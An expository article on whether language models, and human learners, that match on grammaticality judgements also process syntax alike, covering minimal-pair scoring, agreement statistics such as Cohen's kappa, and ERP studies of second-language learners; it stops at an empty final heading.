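# Whether language models that judge grammar alike process syntax alike

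## What it means for models to match on grammar and differ in processing

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Large models rarely make grammatical mistakes, and for about a decade researchers have studied the grammar of language models with methods adapted from research on human speakers. Many of the tests measure only output, so they can't show whether two models with the same score reached their answers through different internal steps. Neurolinguists, who study language in the brain, face the same problem with people, because two groups can judge sentences equally well while their brains respond differently to grammatical errors.

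He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that even networks that compute the same function, returning the same output for every input, may work differently inside. A tie on a grammar test is a much weaker match. How much it tells us about processing depends on how close the tie is and on what kind of processing difference we mean.

### Testing a model on grammar

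Virtually all current models use an architecture called the Transformer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains it for linguists and philosophers. A layer is one stage of the model's processing. It takes a vector (a list of numbers) for each word so far and passes a revised vector to the next stage. An attention head is a component within a layer that gathers information from earlier words, giving some more weight than others. At a verb, for example, it may draw mostly on a subject several words back. A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and its activation is one number. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

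Training begins with random parameters. The network predicts the next word of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This process repeats across a vast amount of text, which doesn't need labels for subjects or verbs. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so runs with different seeds are otherwise identical.

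Next-word probabilities multiply into the probability of a whole sentence:

P(the key is) = P(the) × P(key | the) × P(is | the key)

The bar means "given". Researchers usually work with logarithms, and they call the negative logarithm of a word's probability its surprisal. To turn these numbers into something like a grammaticality judgement, they take a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, one of them grammatical and the other not, and look at which one gets the higher probability. "The cats annoy Tim" should beat "The cats annoys Tim". That example comes from Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, who generated 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs from templates. In the notation of Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, accuracy is

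ACC = (1/N) Σ 1( f(sᵢ) > f(sᵢ′) )

where sᵢ is the grammatical member of pair i, sᵢ′ the ungrammatical one, f the model's score for a sentence, and 1(…) equals one when the inequality holds and zero when it does not. Guessing gives 50%. When Warstadt and colleagues put the same choice to people, the majority vote matched the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs, and individuals matched it on 88.6%.

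The scoring method can change how well a model appears to judge grammar. A researcher can compare the two full sentences, or only the two verbs after a shared beginning. Comparing only the verbs keeps the rest of the sentence from affecting the result. For example, "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous", so a model could prefer "the cats are numerous" without favouring "are" after "the cats". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) compares the verbs, and counts an item as correct only if the model prefers "is" after "the key to the cabinet" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". Early in training, the paper's models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was. Such a model would get half the items right if each sentence were scored separately, but none of the models reached 2% on the paired criterion.

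Why compare within pairs at all, when one could simply look for a probability below which sentences are ungrammatical? Because probability reflects much besides grammar. Wang and colleagues contrast the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a long, well-formed sentence about a key to the cabinets too rusted to fit its keyhole. People make the error in the first sentence often, and almost nobody has occasion to utter the second. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give this a formal treatment. They write the probability of a string s as a sum over possible messages m and over whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

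P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

An unlikely message lowers the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence, even a grammatical one. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because texts mostly mention one moon. If both sentences in a pair express nearly the same message, the probability of the message, P(m), is nearly the same for both, so the difference between the sentences' probabilities mostly reflects grammar. Tests on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs matched the account's predictions, including that probability poorly separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they are unpaired.

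Leivada and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues quote, object that people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a second one, so models that need a comparison already differ from humans. The formal argument answers part of this objection by explaining why no probability threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and why the lack of one is not evidence of missing grammar. It does not rule out that people judge single sentences by some process that has no counterpart in a comparison of probabilities.

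Researchers can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or by quoting those words in a prompt and asking the model which word is likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, explain that prompting also tests whether the model can report its own preferences. In six models, measuring probabilities directly generally worked as well as prompting or better, and the two methods agreed less as the prompts became less like plain next-word prediction.

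The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Dentella and colleagues asked several models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, and concluded that the models could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each sentence with a counterpart and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models scored at or near ceiling on every construction except centre embedding (clauses nested inside clauses), where people also did poorly, scoring 47.1%.

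Prompting has improved as models have grown. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open models and found that those with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked directly, while smaller ones did better when scored on their probabilities. Both methods were accurate, but a model's two sets of answers agreed only weakly. A prompted verdict is therefore a separate behaviour and may come from a different computation. Most commercial models do not expose their probabilities, so grammar comparisons between them have to rely on prompted verdicts.

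### One score, two rules

A test can fail to distinguish two ways of processing. Suppose one model makes the verb agree in number with the first noun in the sentence. Another follows English grammar and makes the verb agree with the head of its subject, the noun that the rest of the subject phrase modifies. Both models choose "is" after "the key to the cabinets", because "key" is both the first noun and the head. After "behind the desks the key", the first model chooses "are" because the first noun is "desks", while the second chooses "is" because the head is still "key".

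| Beginning of sentence | First-noun rule | Nearest-noun rule | Head rule (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the key | is | is | is |
| the key to the cabinets | is | are | is |
| behind the desks the key | are | is | is |

The first-noun model and the head-rule model would each score 100% on a test made of sentences like those in the first two rows. Telling the models apart requires a sentence for which their rules give different answers, so adding more sentences of the same sort or using better statistics would not help.

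The table includes the nearest-noun rule because it is the one researchers have tried hardest to exclude. They use attractors, which are nouns of the wrong number placed between subject and verb, such as "cabinets" in the example. Attractors don't exclude the first-noun rule, because the first noun in these sentences is usually the head of the subject. This is true of both attractor patterns that Warstadt and colleagues illustrate, "The sisters who met Cheryl bake" and "The sisters of Cheryl bake", and of the main template that Yao and colleagues use. Whether or not real models follow the first-noun rule, high accuracy on these sentences is not evidence against it.

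Some real models do use shallow rules, though. Millière reports an experiment by Lee and Schuster on reflexive pronouns in GPT-2. The model performed at ceiling on sentences like "The artist persuaded the lawyers to defend themselves", where the pronoun refers to the nearest noun. It performed at chance on sentences like "The artist promised the lawyers to defend himself", where the pronoun refers to the subject instead, because it tended to make the pronoun agree with the closest noun. (Both sentences are illustrations of the constructions.) Testing only the first construction would have wrongly suggested that GPT-2 had learned the grammatical rule.

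BLiMP has a similar problem. After a word like "what", English requires a gap where the object would otherwise stand, and after "that" it forbids one. The models Warstadt and colleagues tested more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, and failed when it contained a gap it should not have. They concluded that even the successes did not clearly rest on a general rule relating the question word to its gap, and warned against treating a good score on one phenomenon as proof of human-like knowledge. BLiMP's use of templates makes the problem worse. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for sentences of low structural diversity, and a thousand pairs from a single template may come close to one contrast repeated with different words. Researchers can also create the ambiguity deliberately, by training models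 on sentences that fit two rules and then testing them on sentences where the rules give different answers.

### Grades of match

Equal accuracy is the loosest kind of match. On BLiMP, an LSTM (an older design that reads a sentence word by word and carries a running memory) scored 69.8% overall, and Transformer-XL, an early Transformer, scored 69.6%. These averages are close because larger differences on particular kinds of sentences cancel out. An attractor between subject and verb lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 20 points and Transformer-XL's by 5. The LSTM did better than Transformer-XL on irregular verb forms (89.1% to 78.2%) but worse on ellipsis (67.6% to 77.2%).

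Two models match more closely when they give the same answer to every item, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If two models each score 96% and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.96 × 0.96 of the items and both are wrong on 0.04 × 0.04, for a total of 0.923. Each item has only two options, so the models give the same answer whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is on about 92% of items. In a set of 1,000 items, each model makes 40 errors, they share one or two of them, and they disagree on about 77 items.

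Turned around, the same arithmetic means that 92% agreement is no sign of kinship between the models. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, makes this point about raw overlap in general: it mostly restates accuracy. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which *LAION-C* (2025), also from research on vision, gives as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that independent errors would produce. Kappa is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If the two models with 96% accuracy agreed on 95% of items, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.35, which is a modest overlap despite the high raw agreement. For this reason, Song and colleagues used kappa to compare each model's probabilities with its own verdicts, and found values around 0.25.

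Kappa also has limits, which matter when models are accurate. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) notes that kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that kappa is undefined when both systems are perfect, because there are no errors to compare, and that it cannot get near 1 when their accuracies differ. For example, kappa cannot exceed about 0.29 for one model at 96% accuracy and another at 80%. Two models near ceiling make so few errors that the overlap between them is not very informative, so it makes sense to use a harder test.

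Two models can choose the same verb while assigning it very different probabilities. One may give "is" a probability of 0.51 and "are" 0.49, while another gives them 0.99 and 0.01, but both choose "is" in a forced-choice test. Accuracy and the average margin between the right and wrong verbs can also move in opposite directions. In one of the models that Yao and colleagues followed, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% between an early checkpoint and the end of training, while the average log-probability advantage of the right verb rose from 3.21 to 3.48.

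Two language models match most strictly in behaviour when they assign the same probabilities on all inputs, and so compute the same function. Testing a finite list of sentences cannot establish this. It requires a proof or a pair of networks built to match, and even then the two may compute the function in different ways. Most comparisons of real language models use a much weaker standard, equal accuracy on a particular test.

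### When is a group matched?

A further difficulty is that experiments on people typically treat two groups, say native speakers and learners, as equal after reporting that their judgements "did not differ significantly". In *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) found this practice to be widespread and called it misguided. A significance test assesses whether the data would be surprising if the populations behind the samples had the same mean. A negative result may reflect equality or a small or noisy sample.

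Suppose each group has 20 people, scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the means differ by 5 points. The test gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −1 to 11 points. An 11-point gap in grammatical ability could easily accompany a difference in brain response, so finding such a difference between the "matched" groups would not be surprising. To claim equality, researchers need to state in advance how large a difference they would tolerate and show that the confidence interval falls within that margin. Where the groups do differ somewhat, Sassenhagen and Alday recommend including the nuisance variable in the statistical model to account for the difference.

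Language models make this easier because they do not tire, so a researcher can test them on as many sentences as the templates can generate. If two models are each 96% accurate overall and make independent errors, the choice of items alone could make their measured scores differ by about 4 points either way on 192 items, but by only about 0.2 points on 67,000. Adding items will not help, however, if the template leaves out the sentences for which two rules give different results.

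### Levels at which processing can differ

"Different processing" is ambiguous too. A model that follows the first-noun rule and one that follows the head rule use different algorithms, meaning different steps from input to answer. This difference shows up in behaviour when someone tests the models on a sentence for which the two rules give different answers.

Two models that both follow the head rule can still differ in representation or in components. One might store the fact that the subject is plural in a handful of neurons and the other in a pattern spread over hundreds, so that they share an algorithm but differ in representation. Or they could store number in the same way but carry it to the verb through different attention heads, which is a difference in components. Differences in components arise most easily. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their connections,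 leaves the network's computation unchanged, but "head 3" now refers to a different part. So finding that two models use different heads for agreement is little evidence that they process agreement differently in any sense a linguist would care about. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same model family, in which Tigges and colleagues found that components changed during training while the algorithm stayed stable.

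To tell these levels apart, researchers need to measure what happens inside the network and preferably intervene on it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in Transformer models, found that only 19% used interventional methods.

Linguists faced a version of this question long before neural language models existed. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished the sentences a grammar generates from the structures it assigns to them. Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they generate the same sentences, and strongly equivalent if they also assign the same structures. For example, one grammar might divide "the key to the cabinets" into "the" and "key to the cabinets", and another into "the key" and "to the cabinets". If both allow exactly the same sentences of English, no list of good and bad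 sentences can decide between them. Linguists need other evidence, such as which word groups can stand alone or how many readings an ambiguous sentence has.

Equal scores on minimal pairs do not establish even weak equivalence, because the pairs cover only a sample of sentences, not the whole language. Even strong equivalence does not guarantee the same processing. Two parsers can use the same grammar and build the same tree for every sentence but do different things at each word, because one works from the top down and the other from the words up.

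### Event-related potentials

Neurolinguists try to detect differences at each word with event-related potentials (ERPs). In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp record voltage while a person reads or listens. The voltage reflects a lot of brain activity unrelated to the word being processed, so experimenters present dozens of sentences of each type, align the recordings to the moment the critical word appears, and average the segments around it. Activity with no fixed timing relative to the word tends to cancel out. If that background varies by 10 microvolts from one sentence to the next, averaging over 40 sentences reduces the variation to about 1.6 microvolts, low enough to reveal an effect of a few microvolts.

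Any word produces a series of peaks and troughs, so researchers learn little from a single averaged waveform and compare two conditions instead. For example, they take the voltage after "are" in "the key to the cabinets are" and subtract the voltage after "is" in the grammatical version, averaging over a chosen time window and set of electrodes. They name the recurring differences by polarity and approximate time.

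The N400 is a negative deflection about 400 milliseconds after a word, larger when the word is unexpected in meaning. Anderson's (2018) textbook chapter *Neurolinguistics* gives the example "The children's feet have grown so I bought them some new spoons". Kutas and Hillyard first observed the response in 1980, and it has since been replicated hundreds of times. The P600 is a positive deflection from about 500 to 1,000 milliseconds that often follows a grammatical error. In "The ice cream was in the eaten", the last word fits ice cream well enough in meaning but cannot follow "the" as a noun would. Some studies of grammatical errors also report an anterior negativity (usually abbreviated LAN), a negative deflection over the front of the scalp, often on the left. Researchers dispute what these components mean, and the literature does not support a division as neat as Anderson's, which assigns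 the N400 to violations of meaning and the P600 to violations of syntax.

ERPs show precisely when brain activity occurs but only roughly where. Different arrangements of active cells can produce the same pattern at the scalp, so two people with identical ERPs may differ in processing, as may two models that give identical answers.

To compare groups, researchers compute the difference in response between ungrammatical and grammatical sentences within each group, then test whether that difference is larger in one group than in the other. The second test is needed even when the difference is significant in only one group. An effect of 2.0 microvolts (p = 0.03) in native speakers and one of 1.5 microvolts (p = 0.08) in learners could easily be the same effect measured with noise.

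## Experiments on people who judge grammar equally well but show different brain responses

Several experiments have found groups of people who judge sentences about equally well but differ in their ERPs to grammatical errors. Most compare native speakers with adults who learned the language later. Those groups also differ in native language and years of exposure, so a difference in ERPs could have many causes. To control some of these causes, researchers teach people miniature languages in the laboratory, which a learner can master within hours or days. Some of the resulting ERP differences are hard to dismiss, but others are statistically fragile, and the groups' judgements often match less closely than the papers' summaries suggest.

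### Native speakers and learners of a miniature Japanese

In Japanese, the ending *ga* marks a noun as the subject (nominative case) and *o* marks it as the object (accusative case). Either noun can come first, so listeners depend on the endings to know who did what to whom. Mueller, Hirotani and Friederici (2007), in *ERP evidence for different strategies in the processing of case markers*, played sentences with *ga* on both nouns, or *o* on both, to 19 native speakers of Japanese and 24 German speakers who had learned Mini-Nihongo, a miniature version of the language. Mini-Nihongo has 18 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning, such as stems and endings) and seven rules. These generate 2,048 sentences, such as one that means "One pigeon is about to follow two mice".

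The German speakers had first learned Mini-Nihongo about six months earlier, for a previous experiment. They relearned it by playing a computer game for 1 to 3.25 hours, until they could produce sentences without error and scored at least 75% on comprehension. Both groups then heard 512 sentences while the researchers recorded their EEG. Participants had to wait 1.5 seconds after each sentence before pressing a button to judge it. The researchers excluded one learner who made too many errors. Among the rest, accuracy was high in both groups and did not differ significantly between them in any test (all p > 0.10).

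The ERPs to the second noun differed between the groups. In native speakers, both errors produced a broad negativity across the scalp between 350 and 500 milliseconds, which the authors classify as an N400. In learners, only the doubled *ga* produced a reliable negativity, and it was strongest over the front of the head, more like a LAN. Both errors produced a P600 in both groups, but only native speakers had a larger one for the doubled *o* than for the doubled *ga*.

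Mueller and colleagues suggest that the learners used a shortcut, checking only that the second noun had a different ending from the first. This check sorts every test sentence correctly without the listener having to work out who is following whom. Native speakers, on this account, use the endings to assign roles to the nouns. The researchers also suspect that learners listened mainly for *ga*, because its consonant makes it easy to hear, whereas *o* always follows another vowel and three of the four nouns already end in *o*.

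This would be a human counterpart of the first-noun model, which passes an agreement test by a rule that happens to fit the test sentences. But the ERPs do not identify the shortcut, which is inferred from where on the scalp one negativity appeared and from the absence of another. The learners had also passed a comprehension test, so they could assign roles at least some of the time. A more direct test would use sentences for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

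The learners' lack of a negativity for the doubled *o* is also less certain than it sounds. Native speakers had a significant effect and learners did not, but the difference between the groups was not itself significant (p = 0.09). For the doubled *ga*, the groups differed significantly in where the negativity appeared, but not after the researchers rescaled the data to remove overall differences in amplitude (p = 0.06). A broader test that combined group, error, sentence type and scalp region was significant, so the groups probably did differ somewhere, but the evidence is weakest for the details that support the shortcut.

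The authors acknowledge that the two groups' scores may have matched only because both reached the test's ceiling, with so little to learn and ample time to answer. They also warn against treating the learners' scores as proof of native-like proficiency outside Mini-Nihongo. Full Japanese allows two *ga* phrases in some sentences, such as "John-ga biiru-ga suki da" ("John likes beer"). Native speakers know such sentences, but the learners had never encountered one. A second *ga* is therefore rare but possibly grammatical to a native speaker, and plainly an error to a learner. The authors use this to explain why the learners' P600 to the doubled *ga* was larger than the native speakers'. If they are right, that part of the difference comes from what the groups know about other sentences, and could arise even if they process their shared knowledge in the same way.

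In the earlier experiment, the learners judged sentences with a doubled *ga* correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 98.4% for native speakers, and showed no early negativity. Steinhauer, White and Drury (2009), in *Temporal dynamics of late second language acquisition*, point out that the negativity appeared only after further training had brought the learners level with native speakers, with both groups scoring 95 to 99%. They report the same N400 and P600 in both groups and count this as evidence that learners come to process grammar as native speakers do. Mueller and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from what appears to be the same retest, but the disagreement is mostly about how to classify the negativity, which they describe as frontal and not an N400.

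An ERP difference is even harder to interpret when the groups' accuracy is not matched. Mueller, Oberecker and Friederici (2009), in *Syntactic learning by mere exposure*, tested an Italian rule that pairs the auxiliary *sta* with verbs in *-ando* and *può* with verbs in *-are*. The learners listened to correct sentences, without lessons or feedback, and then judged new ones with 89% accuracy, compared with 99% for native speakers. Both groups had an N400-like response to errors, but the positivity that followed was at the back of the head in native speakers and at the front in learners. Mueller and colleagues infer that the native speakers applied a grammatical rule and the learners relied on the forms of particular words. The learners could equally have known the same rule less well. The analysis included only correctly judged sentences, but this removes only part of the problem, because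 if people guess whenever they do not know, about one in eight correct answers at 89% accuracy is a lucky guess.

### One language taught in two ways

Random assignment deals with many of these difficulties, since the groups can share a native language and start with no knowledge of the new one. Morgan-Short and her collaborators used it with Brocanto2, an artificial language with 1,404 possible sentences, each describing a move in a chess-like computer game. For example, "Blom neimo lu neep li praz" means "The square blom-piece switches with the neep-piece". Unlike in English, the verb comes last, and articles and adjectives follow their noun and match its gender.

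In Morgan-Short, Steinhauer and colleagues (2012), *Explicit and Implicit Second Language Training Differentially Affect the Achievement of Native-like*, one group of English-speaking adults received explicit training, in which a recording explained the grammar rules and gave examples. The other group received implicit training, in which they only heard phrases and sentences and saw the matching game boards. Each kind of training took 13.5 minutes, and participants went through it twice. Both groups otherwise did the same practice, which totaled 880 items of understanding and producing sentences, with feedback on whether each answer was right. The researchers recorded ERPs when participants had just risen above chance and again at high proficiency.

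The two groups' judgements did not differ significantly at either stage, but their ERPs to word-order errors, such as a verb where an adjective should be, differed at both. Morgan-Short, Sanz and colleagues (2010), in *Second Language Acquisition of Gender Agreement in Explicit and Implicit Training Conditions*, had already made the same comparison for gender errors, again with similar proficiency in the two groups.

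| Error | Proficiency | ERP after explicit training | ERP after implicit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Low | No significant effect | N400 |
| Word order | High | Anterior positivity, then P600 | Anterior negativity, then P600 with a late anterior negativity |
| Gender of adjective | Low | Late N400 | N400 |
| Gender of adjective | Higher | N400 | N400 |
| Gender of article | Low | No effect reported | N400 |
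| Gender of article | Higher | P600 | P600 |

From the word-order results, Morgan-Short and colleagues conclude that only implicit training produced the brain response typical of native speakers. The gender results do not extend that conclusion, because there the groups had converged by the time they were proficient. Whether these learners "process grammar differently" therefore depends on which piece of grammar one asks about. (Steinhauer and colleagues cite an earlier presentation of the project, according to which only the implicit group showed an anterior negativity and P600 for agreement errors too. The published paper on gender reports no such difference.)

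The word-order result is the best evidence here that people can perform equally well while processing a language differently, because the groups' experience of the language differed for only 27 minutes. But the researchers analysed only 30 of the 41 people they tested (16 with explicit training and 14 with implicit). They excluded people who did not reach low proficiency, did not finish the tasks or had noisy EEG recordings. If these exclusions affected the groups unevenly, groups that were comparable at the start may no longer have been. With samples this small, the study could also have missed a real difference in accuracy.

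Nobody speaks Brocanto2 natively, so "native-like" means that the response resembles one that researchers often find in native speakers of English, German and other languages. Morgan-Short and colleagues note that native speakers do not always produce an anterior negativity. The ERPs show that the two groups responded differently to the same errors. There is weaker evidence for the further claim that one of these responses is the normal one for human grammar.

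Batterink and Neville, by contrast, concluded in 2013 that implicit and explicit training recruit common neural mechanisms for syntactic processing. The Brocanto2 results are partly consistent with this. At high proficiency, both groups showed a P600 to word-order errors, but they differed in the responses before and alongside it. Whether the groups appear to process grammar alike therefore depends on whether researchers treat the P600 as the main sign of grammatical processing or give more weight to early anterior responses.

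### The same learners five months later

Morgan-Short, Finger and colleagues (2012), in *Second Language Processing Shows Increased Native-Like Neural Responses*, retested 21 of the Brocanto2 learners after three to six months without contact with the language. They analysed data from 19, ten from the explicit group and nine from the implicit. Because each learner is compared only with themselves, differences in native language or talent cannot explain a change between the sessions.

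The authors scored judgements with d′ ("d prime"), which measures how well someone tells good sentences from bad ones, apart from any general tendency to answer "good":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of correct sentences the person accepts, and F is the proportion of incorrect sentences they accept. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A person who accepts 90% of the correct sentences and 10% of the incorrect ones has a d′ of z(0.9) − z(0.1) = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. Both groups scored well above 2.5 in both sessions, and scores did not differ significantly between sessions (p = 0.86) or between groups (p = 0.87).

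Meanwhile, the ERPs to word-order errors had changed. Between 500 and 700 milliseconds, both groups now had an anterior negativity that was absent at the end of training, and their P600 had become stronger at the back of the head. Both groups had lost an N400-like negativity, and the explicit group had also lost its unusual anterior positivity. The implicit group had gained an early negativity on the left, which the authors regard as especially native-like. They attribute the changes to a combination of forgetting and consolidation in two memory systems, declarative memory (for facts and words) and procedural memory (for skills).

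The learners forgot some of the language during the break, so their performance did not simply hold steady while their brain responses changed. When they returned, they scored 72% on their first block of comprehension practice, compared with 92% on the first block of the session at the end of training. Eight blocks of practice raised their score to 91% before the EEG recording began. Morgan-Short and colleagues argue that this practice reactivated old knowledge and added nothing new, since the same amount of practice had produced no significant gain at the end of training. That argument is not very strong, because people who start at 92% have little room to improve. Relearning might itself change how someone processes a sentence. The experiment also had no comparison group that repeated the test without a long break, so familiarity with the task could account for some of the change in brain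 responses.

The two training groups are only loosely matched here. If d′ varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.8, groups of ten and nine leave a margin of about 0.8 either way on the difference between them, which is roughly the distance between 89% and 95% correct. The ERP findings are no more secure. The implicit group's early negativity on the left rests on nine people and p = 0.04, in an analysis that covered five time windows and many groups of electrodes. In the original experiment, the full group of 14 had shown an early negativity at the end of training, but it was no longer detectable when the authors reanalysed the nine who returned, using a narrower time window. They attribute its disappearance to these two changes, which is reasonable, but it also means that a component can appear or disappear depending on who is in the sample, without any change in the people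 themselves. The changes that both groups shared deserve more confidence because they are based on all 19 participants.

### Age, proficiency and native language

The dispute over natural languages began with a study of Chinese speakers who had learned English at different ages. Weber-Fox and Neville found in 1996 that those who started before the age of 11 responded to syntactic errors much as native speakers did, with a LAN and a P600. In people who started later, the negativity was no longer stronger on the left, and in the oldest starters the P600 was missing. This looked like a critical period, an age after which the brain can no longer acquire grammar as native speakers do. But the late starters also knew English less well, as Steinhauer and colleagues stress, so the study could not separate the effects of age and proficiency. Matching groups for proficiency is the obvious way to do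 so. If proficiency determines the brain response, late learners as proficient as native speakers should show the same ERPs.

*Electrophysiological Correlates of Second-Language Syntactic Processes* (Díaz, Erdocia and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Pakulak and Neville in which German speakers who had learned English after the age of ten listened to English sentences, some with errors of phrase structure (the way words group into phrases). Their scores matched those of a group of native speakers on the judgement task and on a standardised test of English. Native speakers responded to the errors with an anterior negativity followed by a P600. The German speakers showed only the P600, and it was spread more widely over the scalp. Díaz and colleagues take this to refute the claim that late learners who reach high proficiency process a language as native speakers do.

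The separate test makes this a better match than most. Li (2024) complains in *Can late language learners acquire second language grammar?* that research on late learners seldom includes an independent measure of proficiency. Li cites a count by Lemhöfer and Broersma, who found such a measure in only five of 18 studies from leading experimental psychology journals. The others relied largely on questionnaires and people's ratings of their own ability. When a study matches its groups only on the sentences in the experiment, near-perfect scores may hide large differences in the participants' other knowledge of the language.

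Steinhauer and colleagues, however, report native-like brain responses in some people who learned English late. They tested French and Chinese speakers who had begun English at 12 or later, and classed them as highly proficient if they filled at least 90% of the gaps correctly in a sentence-completion test. Some of the test sentences swapped a noun and a verb, as in "The man hoped to meal the enjoy with friends". Less proficient learners showed only a P600, while highly proficient learners showed a LAN and a P600 that were "statistically indistinguishable" from those of native speakers, whether their first language was French or Chinese. They also cite similar results for English speakers who had learned Spanish, and for Germans and Italians who had learned each other's language.

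"Statistically indistinguishable" ERPs may still differ, and so may judgement scores. Pakulak and Neville could have missed a gap in accuracy, and Steinhauer and colleagues could have missed one in the ERPs, so their findings conflict less than their conclusions do. The two teams also measured proficiency with different tests, and Pakulak and Neville's participants listened while Steinhauer's read.

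The Brocanto2 experiments suggest that proficiency, at least as judgement tasks measure it, does not alone determine how the brain responds to grammar. Both groups learned the language as adults and performed alike, but their brain responses to word-order errors differed. Age of learning alone does not determine these responses either. In an earlier experiment with the original Brocanto, which Steinhauer and colleagues summarise, adults practised for up to 25 hours until they reached 95% accuracy. They then judged sentences with 93% accuracy and showed an anterior negativity and a P600 to syntactic errors. A comparison group who had learned only the words scored 58% and showed no ERP difference between correct and incorrect sentences.

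Díaz and colleagues propose that the learner's native language matters most. Spanish and Basque both make the verb agree with its subject, but only Basque puts a special ending (the ergative) on the subject of a verb that has an object. The researchers tested Spanish speakers who had learned Basque from about the age of four and others who had started as adults (13 people in each group according to the abstract, 25 according to the main text). The early learners judged sentences more accurately, and their ERPs to agreement errors resembled those of native speakers from a previous experiment. Neither group showed the native pattern for ergative errors. Díaz and colleagues conclude that learners do not process a feature missing from their first language the way native speakers do, however early they start and however proficient they become.

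Grammatical gender does not fit this rule well. *Using event-related potentials to track morphosyntactic development in second language learners* (Alemán Bañón, Fiorentino and Gabriele, 2018) tested 78 English-speaking learners of Spanish. English nouns have no gender, yet the most proficient learners showed native-like responses to gender errors. *An ERP study on L2 syntax processing* (Meulman, Stowe and colleagues, 2014) tested speakers of Romance languages, which do have gender, who lived in the Netherlands and spoke Dutch very well. They showed no native-like response to errors of Dutch gender. The paper attributes this to differences between the two gender systems and to the few clues a Dutch noun gives to its gender. On this evidence, having a feature in one's native language is neither necessary nor sufficient for a native-like response to it.

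Dividing learners into "early" and "late" is rather crude. Meulman, Wieling and colleagues (2015), in *Age Effects in L2 Grammar Processing as Revealed by ERPs*, treated age as a continuous variable in 66 advanced learners of German whose native languages were Slavic. Age affected the brain response, but the form of the effect depended on how regular the tested grammar was. For gender, the response changed gradually with age. A study that averages within two age groups cannot distinguish a gradual change from a sharp boundary.

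Second-language learners can resemble native speakers on one grammatical structure but not on another. Morgan-Short and colleagues, in a review of research on grammatical gender, describe a study by Sabourin and Haverkort of German speakers who had lived in the Netherlands for about ten years. These learners judged article-noun agreement in Dutch as accurately as native speakers. Both groups had a P600 to errors, but only the native speakers also had a late negativity. On adjective-noun agreement, the learners were less accurate and had no reported ERP effect. The researchers averaged only correctly judged sentences, which left fewer recordings for adjectives and made an effect harder to detect. Still, a single overall proficiency score would have hidden the difference between the two structures.

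Some linguists have predicted from theory that learners would match native speakers in accuracy while processing sentences differently. According to the Interpretability Hypothesis, adults cannot acquire purely formal features, such as gender, that their native language lacks. Learners may still score well by remembering which word forms tend to occur together. *Neurolinguistic measures of typological effects in multilingual transfer* explains how ERPs could be used to test this hypothesis against a rival that says adults can fully acquire such features. Learners who rely on remembered combinations should respond to a gender error with an N400, as they would to an unexpected word, while learners who have acquired the feature should respond with a P600. This reasoning assumes that people who have acquired a rule respond to violations with a P600, but many native speakers do not.

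### Brain responses without correct judgements

Learners can also show a brain response to grammatical errors that they can't reliably identify. According to Morgan-Short and colleagues' review of work on gender, Tokowicz and MacWhinney (2005) tested English speakers in their first four semesters of university Spanish on sentences in which the article had the wrong gender for its noun. The students' judgements of these sentences were not above chance, but the errors produced a P600. The researchers averaged the responses to all the sentences, including those the students had misjudged. Keeping only the correctly judged sentences would have meant selecting them largely by luck.

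The students may have picked up a regularity that they could not yet use in a deliberate decision. They had probably heard many Spanish nouns with the right article, so a mismatch could register without their knowing what was wrong. Or they may have had some ability to judge the sentences, but too little for the test to distinguish from chance. Either way, a group's ERPs can show a sensitivity that its judgements do not.

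McLaughlin and colleagues (cited by Steinhauer and colleagues) found something similar when American students learned French vocabulary. The students' N400 responses distinguished real French words from invented ones even where their behaviour did not. But ERPs are not always more sensitive than behaviour. Davidson and Indefrey (also reviewed by Morgan-Short and colleagues) gave Dutch speakers a short course in German grammar and tested them a week later. The learners' judgements of adjective endings had become as good as native speakers', and they had developed a P600 for these endings. Their judgements of gender had also improved, but no P600 had appeared.

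### N400 and P600 dominance

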